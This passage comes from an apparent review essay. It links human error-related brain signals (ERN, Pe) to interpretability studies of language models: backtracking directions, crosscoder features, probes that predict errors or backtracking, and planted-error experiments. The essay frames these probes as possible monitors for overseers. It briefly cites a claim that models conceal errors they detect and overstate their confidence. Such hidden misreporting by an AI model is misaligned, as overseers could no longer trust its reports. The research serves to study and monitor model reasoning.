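So as people learn a task, the signal should move from the feedback to the response. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues had seen a similar shift in monkeys. Midbrain neurons that release dopamine at first fired when the animals received a reward. After training, they fired in response to the light that signalled the task, and fired less than usual if an expected reward did not arrive.

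Holroyd and Coles suggested how this could produce an ERN:

1. The basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, register that the expected outcome has become worse.
2. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain briefly fire less.
3. The fall in dopamine releases neurons in the anterior cingulate from inhibition, and their activity appears on the scalp as the ERN.
4. The anterior cingulate uses the signal to learn which of several brain systems should control movement in this task.

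On this account, the ERN is mainly a teaching signal that improves later choices and does not need to correct the present one. This fits the evidence that corrections begin too early for the ERN to trigger them.

### Testing the reward account

Holroyd and Coles had participants learn by trial and error which of two buttons to press for each of six stimuli, winning or losing one cent each time. The ERN at the response was smaller when people had to rely more on feedback. That result fits the predicted shift, and so does the ERN's growth as people learn a task. But the growth does not clearly favour the reward account over the conflict account, because someone who knows the rule well should also activate the correct response more strongly after a slip, which would increase conflict.

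The same difficulty arises in their second experiment, a flanker task in which one target letter appeared on 80% of trials and the other on 20%. Participants made errors on nearly 70% of trials when the rare letter was flanked by the common one, but on less than 5% when the common letter was flanked by the rare one. The ERN was much larger in the second case. Holroyd and Coles explained that people expected to be right there, so an error was a worse outcome relative to what they expected. Yeung and colleagues reproduced the pattern without any prediction of errors by biasing their model toward the common letter and its response. After an error on a common letter, the correct response became active quickly and conflict was high. However, the model's ERN was too small when the rare letter was the target.

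The reward account also doesn't explain how the brain detects an error. In their simulation of this flanker task, Holroyd and Coles supplied the model with the information that a response was wrong and modelled only what the brain might do with it. Yeung and colleagues suggest that conflict could provide this information, in which case the two accounts would describe different stages of one process.

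Evidence on dopamine is mixed. Melloni, Urbistondo and colleagues (2012), in *The extended fronto-striatal model of obsessive compulsive disorder*, list a study of 12 people in which amphetamine, which increases dopamine, greatly enlarged the ERN without changing reaction times. This effect can't be attributed to dopamine alone, because amphetamine also acts on other chemical messengers. Yohimbine, which blocks certain receptors for noradrenaline, also enlarged the ERN, and the sedatives lorazepam and alprazolam reduced it. Amphetamine is also an imperfect test of a theory that attributes the ERN to a brief fall in dopamine. LoTemplio and colleagues cite several studies that found no clear link between dopamine and the ERN, and others that found a link only for particular dopamine receptors.

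Researchers have also reinterpreted the feedback wave. Early work compared brain activity after good and bad feedback and attributed the difference to an extra negative wave after bad feedback. According to LoTemplio and colleagues, evidence now points to a positive wave after rewards, called the reward positivity, which is weaker or missing after bad feedback. This wave could still reflect a reward prediction error. But the reinterpretation undermines the argument that mistakes and negative feedback produce the same negative signal, and it is unclear how much, if any, of the older work on feedback applies to the ERN.

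The reward account cannot readily explain the wave on correct trials either, since a correct response should leave the expected outcome unchanged or improve it. William Alexander and Joshua Brown tried to explain all these cases with their 2011 predicted response-outcome model. In it, the medial frontal cortex learns which outcomes usually follow an action and responds when an expected outcome fails to occur, whether that outcome would have been good or bad. Errors produce a large signal mainly because people usually expect to succeed, so success should produce the larger signal where errors are the norm. The model therefore separates how unexpected an outcome is from how bad it is, which the reward account combines.

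### Judging one's own choice

None of these accounts directly gives the probability that a response was wrong, which people estimate when they report their confidence. The simplest way to estimate it is to reuse the evidence behind the choice. The review *Metacognition* describes a model by Kepecs and Mainen that equates confidence with the evidence supporting one choice over another.

Such a system cannot detect its own errors when choosing between two answers. Suppose someone has to decide whether a briefly shown arrow pointed left or right, and the evidence favours right by 2 to 1. The person answers "right" with 67% confidence. If the arrow pointed left, the noise that caused the mistake also raised the confidence in it. Confidence can never fall below 50%, because the person always chooses the answer that the evidence favours. The person could therefore report having guessed, but never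 that the answer was probably wrong. With ten possible answers, even the best might have a probability of only 20%. That would be a useful warning, but no other answer would look better than the chosen one.

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, instead treat confidence as a second-order judgement, made by a system connected to the one that chose but distinct from it. The computation is the same as judging someone else's performance. Suppose the evaluating system has its own evidence about the arrow, with independent noise. From the choice, "right", and the 80% accuracy of such choices, it computes odds of 4 to 1 that the arrow pointed right. Its own evidence favours left by 12 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 4 to 12, or a 25% probability that the choice was correct, so the system can judge that the choice was probably wrong.

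The second system can detect the first system's errors only to the extent that its evaluation is independent. If both had exactly the same noise, they would always agree and the second would detect no errors. If they shared some of the noise, the second would detect some errors but miss those caused by the shared noise.

The separation may be in space, with different brain systems holding different evidence, or in time. In the flanker task, late information about the middle letter can contradict an early response without a separate observer. *Metacognition in human decision-making* argues that confidence and error monitoring both depend on such processing after the decision. Conflict between the early response and the later evidence could therefore be one source of a second-order judgement.

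People report their errors without feedback, which a system limited to its original evidence could not do in a choice between two answers. Deliberate reports are much slower than either corrections or the ERN, however. In an experiment by Rabbitt that Yeung and colleagues describe, young adults who had a second to respond reported 79% of their errors, after about 700 ms on average. Corrections took about 250 ms. When the next stimulus appeared 150 ms after the error, participants reported only 56% of their errors.

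The second-order account seems to fit the later error positivity (Pe) better than the ERN. Imhof and Rüsseler cite work linking the Pe to confidence in the response as well as to awareness. In a study of the ERN, participants had to look away from a stimulus but sometimes glanced towards it and quickly corrected themselves. The ERN was equally large whether or not they noticed the error. The conflict account predicts this result because the wrong and right eye movements competed in both cases. The 2025 experiment with hidden targets also fits the conflict account. Without a visible target, no correct response could compete strongly, and the ERN was very weak even though people noticed most of their errors.

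But other work has found that the size of the ERN does correlate with people's judgements of their accuracy, so the division is not clean. Fleming and Daw offer a general theory of self-evaluation that does not tie confidence to a particular brain wave, which also makes it hard to refute with ERN data. The main predictions of the accounts are:

| Account | When the signal should appear | What should make it larger | Function |
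|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator | After the response, once the brain has identified the correct one | A greater difference between the actual and correct responses | Detect the error |
| Conflict monitoring | Mostly before a correct response and after an error | Strong activation of both responses, as after a congruent error | Increase attention and supply information for detecting errors |
| Reward prediction error | At the first sign of a worse outcome, which moves from the feedback to the response with learning | A larger fall in the expected outcome | Improve later choices |
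| Predicted response-outcome model | When an expected outcome fails to occur | A stronger expectation of that outcome | Update predictions about actions |
| Second-order confidence | When the evaluation has evidence that the choice did not use, with no fixed delay | Stronger evidence against the choice | Estimate whether the choice was correct and guide what to do next |

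## Internal activity just before a model backtracks

Psychologists who study the ERN can define an error first and then look for the brain activity that follows it. Most research on backtracking instead starts with the places where a model revised its reasoning, and compares the hidden states shortly before them with hidden states elsewhere. Researchers then don't have to check each step of the reasoning, but they find signals of revision, whether or not the model had made a mistake.

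### A direction from the preceding sentence

Ward and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 300 prompts in ten categories. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B reasoned about them, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which the DeepSeek model backtracked. The researchers then averaged hidden states to get directions for steering the model. A direction taken from the backtracking sentence itself might reflect only that the model had already written "Wait", so they also tried earlier positions and steered the model with the direction from each.

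At layer 10, the window 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking sentence worked best. It usually covers the beginning of the previous sentence. In the pens example, it would run roughly from the end of "170 pens" to the first few words of the next sentence, so it would fall just after the error. A signal at that point would give an overseer about one sentence of warning.

The base model was Llama-3.1-8B. DeepSeek had turned it into a reasoning model by distillation, training it to imitate reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Ward and colleagues gave the base model the same reasoning texts to read and computed a second direction from its hidden states. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where identical directions score 1 and two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always score close to 0. The second direction was about as effective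 as the first at making the reasoning model backtrack, and neither made the base model backtrack.

Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something that precedes backtracking, and that later training taught the model to backtrack in response to it. Their evidence supports this for the one pair of models they examined, but they don't know what the direction represents. In a shorter account of the work, Ward, Lin and colleagues say they tested whether it represents something like uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive.

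### Checking what the direction does

The layer-10 direction from the base model seems to work through computations in the layers above it, rather than by directly raising the score of the word "wait". Ward and colleagues tested this with the logit lens. A model computes its logits, the scores for each possible next token, by multiplying the last layer's hidden state by a matrix with a row for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a hidden state or direction from an earlier layer, which shows which tokens it would favour if the model stopped there. The layer-10 direction did not favour "wait" or "but". Directions from later layers did, but they were less effective for steering.

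Besides random noise, Ward and colleagues tried four other interventions for comparison, including the average hidden state and a direction taken from steps of deduction. None increased "wait" nearly as much as the backtracking direction. With noise added, the model still seemed to write coherent text but backtracked more, which they did not explain. The model may backtrack partly in response to any disturbance in its activity. If so, a rise in backtracking under steering is weak evidence about what a direction means.

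Counting words is also an imperfect way to measure backtracking. Without steering, GPT-4o classified 63% of sentences containing "wait" as backtracking, while the researchers classified about 83% of such sentences that way. Under strong steering, GPT-4o's figure fell to 48%, so some of the extra "waits" probably did not introduce a revision.

*Reflection Steering* (2026) points out that reflective and non-reflective hidden states also differ in what the model is reasoning about, in token position and in the length of the trace (the written chain of thought). A direction computed as a difference of means can mix all of these together, so part of a backtracking direction might represent being far into a long argument.

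The direction was a poor probe for backtracking. When Ward and colleagues projected ordinary hidden states onto it, they found it active across most of the text, including places where no backtracking followed. In one trace about an ant walking along the edges of a cube, the projection was positive at many tokens that were nowhere near a "wait". The model also backtracked in places where the direction was absent, and small amounts of steering had little effect. The researchers suggest that the direction is one of several signals that the model combines.

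Steering experiments are limited evidence that a direction would work as a monitor. In ordinary text, the projection onto that direction may vary for many reasons unrelated to backtracking, so a direction that causes a behaviour when used for steering can still predict it poorly.

### Features that promote or suppress "wait"

Troitskii and colleagues split the same distilled model's hidden states into thousands of components, called features, and looked for the ones that affected the probability of "wait". They did not build a direction from labelled sentences.

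Their tool was a crosscoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

h ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + … + b

Each v is a vector giving the direction of one feature, each f measures how active that feature is, and b is a constant. The activations are never negative, and training pushes most of them to zero. A crosscoder reconstructs the hidden states of two models at once, in this case the layer 15 hidden states of the distilled model and its base model on the same text. The two models share the activations f but have their own vectors v. If a feature's vector is long in the distilled model and close to zero in the base model, the feature probably arose during the reasoning training. This crosscoder had 32,768 features.

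To rank them, the researchers cut reasoning texts off just before the first "wait" and measured M, the total probability of "wait" in its various spellings as the next token. The contribution of a feature is the amount by which M falls when its activation is set to zero. Measuring this directly would take a separate run of the model for each feature on each text, so they used an approximation, which they call latent attribution:

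contribution of feature j ≈ fⱼ × (vⱼ · ∇M)

The gradient ∇M describes how M changes with small changes in the hidden state, so the term in brackets is the change in M per unit of movement along the feature's direction. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 and each unit adds 0.03 to the probability of "wait". Its estimated contribution is 0.06, so removing it would lower a probability of 0.40 to about 0.34. This approximation assumes that the slope stays constant as the activation falls to zero, which it may not.

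Troitskii and colleagues averaged the contributions over 620 texts and kept the 50 features that most promoted "wait" and the 50 that most suppressed it. The promoting features were mostly active on words such as "wait" and "But", and many of them may only help to produce the word. The suppressing features were more varied. One was active on full stops at the end of a line of reasoning, and another on the final answers to maths problems, which makes sense because there is less need for "wait" once the model has finished. More of the suppressing features appeared to be specific to the reasoning model, though the researchers caution that the crosscoder's classification is imperfect. If the classification is right, training gave the model new ways to suppress backtracking as well as new ways to start it.

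The researchers first steered with all 100 features on the earlier problem about three primes. Some promoting features quickly reduced the text to repetitions of "wait". Other features led the model to start over, recall irrelevant facts, express uncertainty or wrap up. The researchers then tested four features on 100 maths problems, chosen because the model wrote "wait" on them without steering. The unsteered model had solved 81 of them. The researchers steered only the first 100 tokens of each answer because steering throughout made the text worse.

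| Feature steered | Effect on "wait" in the ranking | Problems solved | Median change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 81 | |
| 188 | Suppresses | 84 | +28% |
| 744 | Suppresses | 81 | +39% |
| 25929 | Suppresses | 79 | +21% |
| 31748 | Promotes | 61 | +45% |

With only 100 problems, the scores for the three suppressing features are indistinguishable from the baseline. The drop to 61 is too large to be chance, but it does not prove that extra backtracking harms reasoning, because an equally strong push in a random direction, which was not tested, might also have lowered the score. All four features made the answers longer, including the three that should have made "wait" less likely.

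### How "Wait" takes shape across the layers

In *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2026) traced how "Wait" emerges from layer to layer. They ran two small reasoning models on 200 school maths problems and applied the logit lens at every layer to the token immediately before each "Wait". This gave 535 positions in a distilled 7-billion-parameter model and 1,553 in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

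In the 28-layer distilled model, words that mark a turn or a summary, such as "but" and "so", became prominent in layers 16 to 21. "Wait" entered the 20 highest-ranked tokens only at layer 21 and then rose towards the final layer. Layers 8 to 15 contained a direction that separated prompts asking for detailed reasoning from those asking for concise reasoning. When Du and colleagues added "Be concise" to the prompt, the hidden states moved along this direction towards brevity, probability shifted from "but" to "so" in the middle layers, and "Wait" became less likely. "Be detailed" had the opposite effects.

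Du and colleagues liken this sequence to human metacognition, in which a person monitors their own thinking and then adjusts it. The data don't fully support the comparison, because a direction that separates detailed from concise reasoning concerns how much to write and may carry no information about mistakes. The sequence also takes place while the model computes a single token, so reading layer 16 instead of layer 28 gives an overseer almost no extra time.

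This study and the ranking by Troitskii and colleagues looked only at positions where the model was about to write "wait". They show what contributes to the word but not how often the same pattern occurs without it, which also limits their use for monitoring.

### Predicting a backtrack in the next step

A monitor has to predict, at every point in the text, whether the model will backtrack. *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* (2026) tests this kind of prediction. An automated system labelled chunks of reasoning, and only 3% to 10% contained backtracking. The study compared linear probes on hidden states with predictors that used only surface features of the text.

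The text alone was quite informative, with an AUROC of up to 0.80. Probes did better at detecting backtracking under way and at predicting whether it would start in the next step. At a false-positive rate of 5%, they caught up to 47% of cases.

These two figures use different measures, so the gap between them is hard to judge. If the scores of positive and negative cases follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.80 corresponds roughly to catching 32% of cases at a 5% false-positive rate, and catching 47% at that rate corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.87. On that assumption, the hidden states add something useful, but much of the signal is already in the text. The figures are also the study's best. Even with 47% of cases caught, only about one alarm in three would be correct if 5% of chunks backtrack.

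The study also found that backtracking is highly autocorrelated, meaning that a chunk with backtracking tends to have others near it. Some predictions are therefore easier than they look, because once a model has started to revise, a probe or a reader can guess that it will probably revise again. Early warning depends mostly on predicting the first backtrack in a series, when there is no recent revision to predict it from.

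### Bursts of backtracking

*The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) studied how these series relate to the final answer, using 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The same model, with its reasoning mode switched off, labelled every line and gave it a backtracking score. Low scores mostly marked small checks, and high scores marked contradictions or abandoned approaches. A line counted as a backtrack if its score passed a threshold, and backtracks that began within 500 words of each other belonged to the same burst.

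The table gives the results for the 2024 problems, with the threshold at 50 or 60 and counting only bursts of two or more.

| | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with at least one backtrack | 77–80% | 98–99% |
| Median position of the first backtrack | About 2,500 words | About 3,500 words |
| Bursts per trace | 1.2 | 3.9–4.0 |
| Share of backtracks that fall in a burst | 47–50% | 79–80% |
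| Share of lines that backtrack in the last twentieth of the trace | 1.6–1.7% | 9.5–9.9% |

Most correct traces contained at least one backtrack, so a single backtrack is a poor sign of failure. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi argue that early, isolated repairs are often healthy, whereas clusters late in a trace suggest the model is stuck. They also found that wrong traces were longer and burstier in 11 other combinations of model and problem set.

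Some of this difference comes from length. The median wrong trace had about 14,900 words, so it had much more room for bursts than the median correct one, which had about 5,800. Length also complicates the claim about early repairs. The first backtrack comes later in wrong traces when measured in words, but earlier as a share of the trace: about a quarter of the way through a typical wrong trace and more than 40% of the way through a typical correct one. The difference at the end of the trace is harder to attribute to length, because the researchers compared traces at the same relative position. It may still partly reflect difficulty, since hard problems probably produce both more revisions and more wrong answers.

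The researchers also turned bursts into a rule for stopping a trace early, using only the text written so far. Without any filter, 73.2% of the 2024 traces were correct. Applied at 2,000 words, the rule discarded 22% of traces, and 73.5% of the rest were correct, hardly better than discarding traces at random. At 5,000 words it discarded 65%, and accuracy among the rest fell to 68.2%. Accuracy clearly improved only at 12,000 words, where it rose to 79.4%, but discarding every trace longer than 12,000 words gave 80.6%. The rule greatly outperforms a fixed length limit at 2,000 or 5,000 words, as Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi emphasise, but limits that short discard most of the good traces. Bursts in the visible text seem to become a useful warning of failure only late in the trace.

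### The parts of the backtracking circuit

Backtracking may contribute little to success, since the two are so loosely related. *Backtracking is Decorative*, a 2026 study of models trained with reinforcement learning, tested this by removing the internal signal that drives the interruption. The models backtracked about half as often, and their accuracy did not change. The result held across several model families, in mathematics and other kinds of reasoning.

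In one model, the study mapped the circuit that leads to an interruption. It has four parts:

- a sensor
- an evaluator, which tracks whether the current line of reasoning is correct
- a gate, which combines the outputs of the sensor and the evaluator
- an actuator, which produces a word such as "Wait" or "Actually"

The base model already has the sensor, evaluator and actuator, and reinforcement learning adds the gate. This fits well with Ward and colleagues' finding that a direction present in the base model causes backtracking only after further training. The direction could be part of the sensor or the evaluator, neither of which would affect backtracking in a model without a gate.

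The match is uncertain because the two studies examined different kinds of training. Ward and colleagues, like Troitskii and colleagues, used a distilled model, and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports evidence that distilled models and models trained with reinforcement learning learn fundamentally different things. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) provide better evidence for an evaluator. They built a direction in Qwen3-8B from a guessing game with feedback, without using backtracking labels, and found that the model's position along it dropped sharply right before backtracking in maths problems.

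The circuit's gate is diffuse, so reproducing it required interventions that changed the hidden states along many directions at once, and steering along a few was not enough. A probe limited to one direction might likewise measure the evaluator's signal well and still miss the gate's output. How the gate combines its inputs also depends on the subject matter, and a framework registered in advance correctly predicted the gate's sign in every domain tested. If the same evaluator signal encourages backtracking in one domain and discourages it in another, a probe for coming backtracking would relate differently to errors in each.

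The experiment can't establish that the backtracking is "decorative". About half of it survived the intervention, and that half could include the revisions that matter. The average could also be unchanged because the intervention fixed a few answers and spoiled a few others.

Other studies suggest that some changes of course are useful. *BODHI* (2026) took partial solutions to maths problems, appended a stray step from a different line of reasoning, and measured how often models still reached the right answer. Models trained with reinforcement learning recovered more often than distilled versions, by 4% to 7% for three models and by 29% for a fourth. They were also more likely to turn back from dead ends in mazes. However, the maths test measured recovery by the final answer, and a model can recover without writing "Wait".

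*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examined models that reason through repeated internal steps instead of written text. It counted a backtrack when one answer led for at least three steps but a different answer became final. This happened in 32% of cases, and accuracy in those cases was 34% higher than in the others. In 72% of backtracks, the abandoned answer was the wrong option that most resembled the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. But only 52% of backtracks ended at the correct answer. These backtracks also always involve a change of answer, which a written "Wait" often does not.

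A written "Wait" can give an overseer a useful sign of uncertainty even if the revision that follows doesn't improve the answer. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* compared models' written reasoning with the answers that probes predicted from their activations. It found that models often kept writing out deliberation when their activations already pointed to an answer, especially on easy tasks. However, moments such as "Wait" and "Aha" seemed to occur in responses where the model was genuinely uncertain.

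### Backtracking as a prediction target

Models often double-check their answers, as in the three-primes example. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) examined what three 32-billion-parameter models did after proposing an answer partway through their reasoning. At least half the time, the next word was one like "Wait" or "But", although about 87% of the traces never proposed a second answer. Even a perfect backtracking probe would therefore raise many alarms about answers the model was going to keep.

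The labels cause a different problem when the model makes a mistake and carries on. Since no revision follows, the training data label that point as negative, the same as sound reasoning, and training pushes the probe to give it a low score. If the hidden states there contain information about the mistake, a probe for backtracking learns to ignore that information when it does not lead to a revision. An overseer most needs an alarm in these cases, because the model will not correct the mistake itself.

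## Hidden states that mark errors the model does not correct

To test whether a model registers mistakes it never corrects, researchers have to label the mistakes directly. Even if the hidden states at these errors differ from those at sound steps, the difference may not affect what the model does next. An overseer who only wants an alarm doesn't need such an effect, but it would be evidence that the probe detects something the model uses, rather than just a correlate of errors such as problem difficulty.

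### The wrong sum and the right one in one hidden state

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied errors in simple addition. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, problems such as 327 + 471 and recorded its hidden state at the equals sign, just before it wrote the answer. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, and most of its errors involved the first digit, so the researchers trained one set of probes to predict the first digit Gemma was about to write and another to predict the first digit of the correct sum. They used 800 additions, half of which Gemma got wrong.

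In the last few layers, the best probes of both kinds were right more than 90% of the time. Probes that treated the digit as an angle on a circle did well, and those that treated it as a position along a line did badly, because the hidden states arrange the ten digits roughly in a circle.

An error detector can compare the two predictions. It flags an error if, for example, the hidden state before the answer to 327 + 471 points to 7 as the correct first digit but 8 as the one Gemma is about to write. Most of the detectors that Sun and colleagues built, including a small neural network trained directly to predict errors, were more than 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

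The probes do not seem to have simply learned to add. At layer 5, probes could read the digits of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes at that depth could not predict the sum. Sun and colleagues think the probes sharpen partial, noisy information that Gemma fails to turn into the right output. They do not conclude that Gemma holds a clean copy of the right answer.

The detectors also worked on written reasoning, though only on school problems that needed just addition, with each step in a fixed format. Detectors trained on isolated sums judged about 85% of these steps correctly without further training. The researchers then used one detector to prompt corrections. When it flagged a step, they added a remark that the step looked suspicious and had Gemma redo the equation. Of 685 steps, the detector flagged 178 wrong ones and 22 right ones. With the best wording, Gemma kept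 all 22 right answers but corrected only 21 of the 178 wrong ones.

This detector predicts an error before the model writes the wrong digit, unlike the ERN, which follows the error. In the pens example, the detector would raise an alarm just before "170".

### Planting an error in otherwise identical text

In the weekend project on a distilled 7-billion-parameter R1 model, a signal did track the mistake. Its author made pairs of sound and faulty texts by cutting the model's own solutions to maths problems about halfway through, at a full stop or line break, and changing the last number before the cut to create the faulty version. The author then measured how much this change raised the model's scores for words such as "Wait", "But" and "Actually" as the next token.

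Of about 49,000 pairs, the author kept the 44% in which the change raised those scores substantially. The error direction therefore comes from mistakes that already made a correction more likely. It might differ or be absent for mistakes that don't have this effect.

Within that selection, the direction clearly affects whether the model corrects itself. Besides patching it, the author held it at a fixed value while the model wrote. The model started to correct sound reasoning when the value was typical of faulty text, and it accepted plain mistakes, including a claim that Tokyo is the capital of France, when the value was typical of sound text. The direction raises the score of "Wait" a little directly, but most of its effect comes through computations in later layers.

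There is less evidence that the direction activates on errors the model does not correct. The difference at the altered number faded as the text went on. The strongest activation in natural reasoning fell on an uncorrected mistake, but this is one example from text whose errors nobody had labelled. The author acknowledged that the project had not tested precision (the share of activations that fall on real errors) or recall (the share of real errors that activate the direction), so it is unclear how well the direction would detect errors.

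### Predicting a wrong answer

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested their probes more systematically, but the probes predicted whether the final answer was wrong, not whether a step was faulty. They trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token of complete solutions to 100 maths problems, then tested them on 200 others. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small model not specially trained to reason, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95. Asking the model how confident it was gave 0.67, and checking whether five separate attempts agreed gave 0.82. Qwen2.5-3B had the best result of the five models with a separate test set. The other four scored between 0.72 and 0.85, and the only reasoning model, a distilled 7-billion-parameter version of R1, scored 0.85.

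A probe can get a good AUROC on this task just by recognising hard problems, since models get more of those wrong. To check for this, Yuan and colleagues generated five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared the probe's scores for right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Only problems with both right and wrong solutions can be used. The effect size d is the difference between the average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation, and it is positive when wrong solutions get higher error scores.

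| Model | Problems with mixed outcomes | d |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.69 |
| Distilled R1, 7B | 14 | −0.30 |

Three ordinary models passed the check. The 14-billion-parameter model showed almost no effect, although the paper's text gives a range that starts at 0.55. In the reasoning model, the difference was in the opposite direction from the one expected and was not significant (p = 0.447). The researchers attribute this to having only 14 mixed problems, but Qwen2.5-7B showed a clear effect with 13. The reasoning model's AUROC of 0.85 could therefore come largely from recognising hard problems.

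In the paper's most surprising result, the hidden state after the first step of reasoning predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.79. The researchers describe this as 98% of the performance on the full solution, which was 0.80 in a sample of 89. The headline figure of 0.95 comes from the larger sample of 200, so comparing it with 0.79 doesn't show how much the probe gains after the first step. The 95% interval for the first-step result is wide, from 0.63 to 0.84, and the reasoning model scored only 0.69.

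The first step often contains no error yet, so a probe that predicts failure from it may only be forecasting from the difficulty of the problem. The comparison within problems doesn't rule this out, because it concerned whole solutions. A simple classifier given only the words of the first step did much worse than the probe, with an AUROC of 0.59, but a more capable one might do better with the same text.

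When asked, the models expressed almost as much confidence in wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5 on average) as in right ones (4.87). Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models conceal errors they have detected. A more mundane explanation is that the models give nearly everything a high rating.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) found much the same for single steps. Four ordinary open models stated their confidence after every step of a maths solution, and Claude Opus 5.5 located the first error in each of about 2,000 faulty solutions. At that error, the models' average confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by ten points or more at fewer than 9% of errors in Llama and fewer than 2% in the other three, so it rarely changed enough to signal an error, whatever the hidden states contain.

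### Four attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues then tried to raise accuracy with their probe. They removed or reversed the probe's direction while the model wrote, used the probe to choose among several solutions, asked the model to revise answers, and patched in hidden states from correct solutions. The table shows the main results. The baselines differ because the experiments used different problems.

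| Intervention | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or reverse the error direction | 53% → 47–56% | 60% → 60–64% |
| Choose the solution with the lowest error score out of 12 | 62% (random choice: 56%) | 70% (random choice: 72%) |
| Ask for a revision of every answer known to be wrong | 60% → 61% | 70% → 71% |
| Replace hidden states with those from a correct solution | 65% → 35% | 33% → 33% |
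| Blend the two sets of hidden states equally | 65% → 0% | 33% → 7% |

The probe's failure to choose well among finished solutions is further reason to think that a good part of its 0.95 AUROC comes from differences between problems. At least one of the 12 solutions was right on 88% of problems for the smaller model and 91% for the larger, and a simple majority vote reached 75% for both. A probe that could rank attempts at the same problem as well as an AUROC of 0.95 suggests should have done much better than 62%. The failure isn't evidence about whether the signal is causal, because choosing among finished solutions doesn't change any hidden states.

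In the revision experiment, accuracy rose by only one point even when the researchers knew which answers were wrong, which suggests that detection is not the main obstacle. Theron came to the opposite conclusion by changing the confidence written after the first faulty step. Models corrected the error 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often when the stated confidence was 10% instead of 95%. The two results are compatible because Theron placed the doubt at the exact step that failed and used only problems the model sometimes solved, while Yuan and colleagues asked for revisions of finished answers, including answers to problems the model may have been unable to solve.

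Doubt in the wrong place is harmful. When Theron put the same 10% after sound steps, the share of problems solved fell by up to 22.8 points. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) also found that inserting a phrase such as "Hmm, I'm not sure" helped models recover, but it tested only solutions that had already failed, so it could not measure this harm. Written doubt can evidently start a repair, but these models seem to lack a reliable way to turn an error signal in their hidden states into doubt in the text.

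Yuan and colleagues regard patching as their strongest evidence that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can be used to detect errors but not to correct them. But two solutions to the same problem usually differ in wording and order, so their hidden states differ in much more than correctness, and blending them ruined the output. The weekend project patched between texts that differed in only one number, and its patch had the intended effect.

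One result goes against the paper's conclusion. In the patching experiment, subtracting the error direction raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. The percentages fit a sample of 15 problems, which would make this a gain of two problems. A result that small is weak evidence either way about whether the signal is causal.

The interventions also tested only whether the signal could produce more correct answers. An error signal could prompt a revision, as the direction in the weekend project did, without containing information about the correct answer.

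### Right answers after wrong reasoning

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* reports that models often gave right answers despite uncorrected errors. GPT-5 wrote the opening of each solution with a planted arithmetic error, and a reasoning model continued from there. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. After the planted error "3 + 4 = 6", a distilled 32-billion-parameter R1 model reached $20 in its reasoning. In its final answer, it added 3 and 4 correctly and gave $18, without mentioning the discrepancy.

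On school problems, the R1 models usually recovered silently in this way and corrected the slip within their reasoning in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B, another reasoning model, did so in 43% of cases and recovered silently in 20%. The paper attributes silent recovery to a hidden ability to detect errors.

The models might instead redo the calculation when they write the answer, which doesn't require detecting the error. To test this, the researchers hid the question and left only the faulty reasoning. The R1 models still recovered in 41% to 67% of cases, but the reasoning contained the numbers needed to redo the calculation. In the published example, the model added 3 and 4 again. When the researchers ended the reasoning immediately after the slip, the R1 models recovered in 67% to 80% of cases and Qwen3-4B in 81%, as we would expect if the models calculated the final answer afresh. The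 evidence against memorisation is stronger, because the R1 models' recovery rate stayed at around 70% on new problems with different numbers and settings.

Silent recovery is much rarer when the error is the model's own. On unaltered problems, it occurred in at most 1.9% of all cases, but most solutions contained no wrong conclusion to recover from. A fairer comparison includes only solutions whose reasoning ended in a wrong answer. Among these, the four models recovered silently in roughly 5% to 11% of cases on school problems. The gap probably exists because the planted errors were in sums the models could do, whereas their own mistakes more often involve something they misunderstood or could not do. Experiments with planted errors may therefore overstate how well models recover in normal use.

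The researchers also extracted a "critique vector" from these runs. They averaged hidden states over the final answer and subtracted the average for unaltered runs from the average for runs that had recovered from an error. These two groups differ both in recovery and in the presence of faulty reasoning. A probe trained on this contrast classed nearly all recoveries as recoveries, but also about two-thirds of the runs that had failed to recover. A probe that tracked only recovery should have rejected nearly all of the failed runs, so the contrast probably partly reflects the faulty text, although the researchers treat the two-thirds figure as close to chance.

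A new probe, trained only on runs with a planted error, separated recoveries from failures with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on school problems. But it read the hidden states of the final answers, which were right in the recoveries and wrong in the failures, so it may have picked up the content of the answer. Its signal would also come too late for an early warning.

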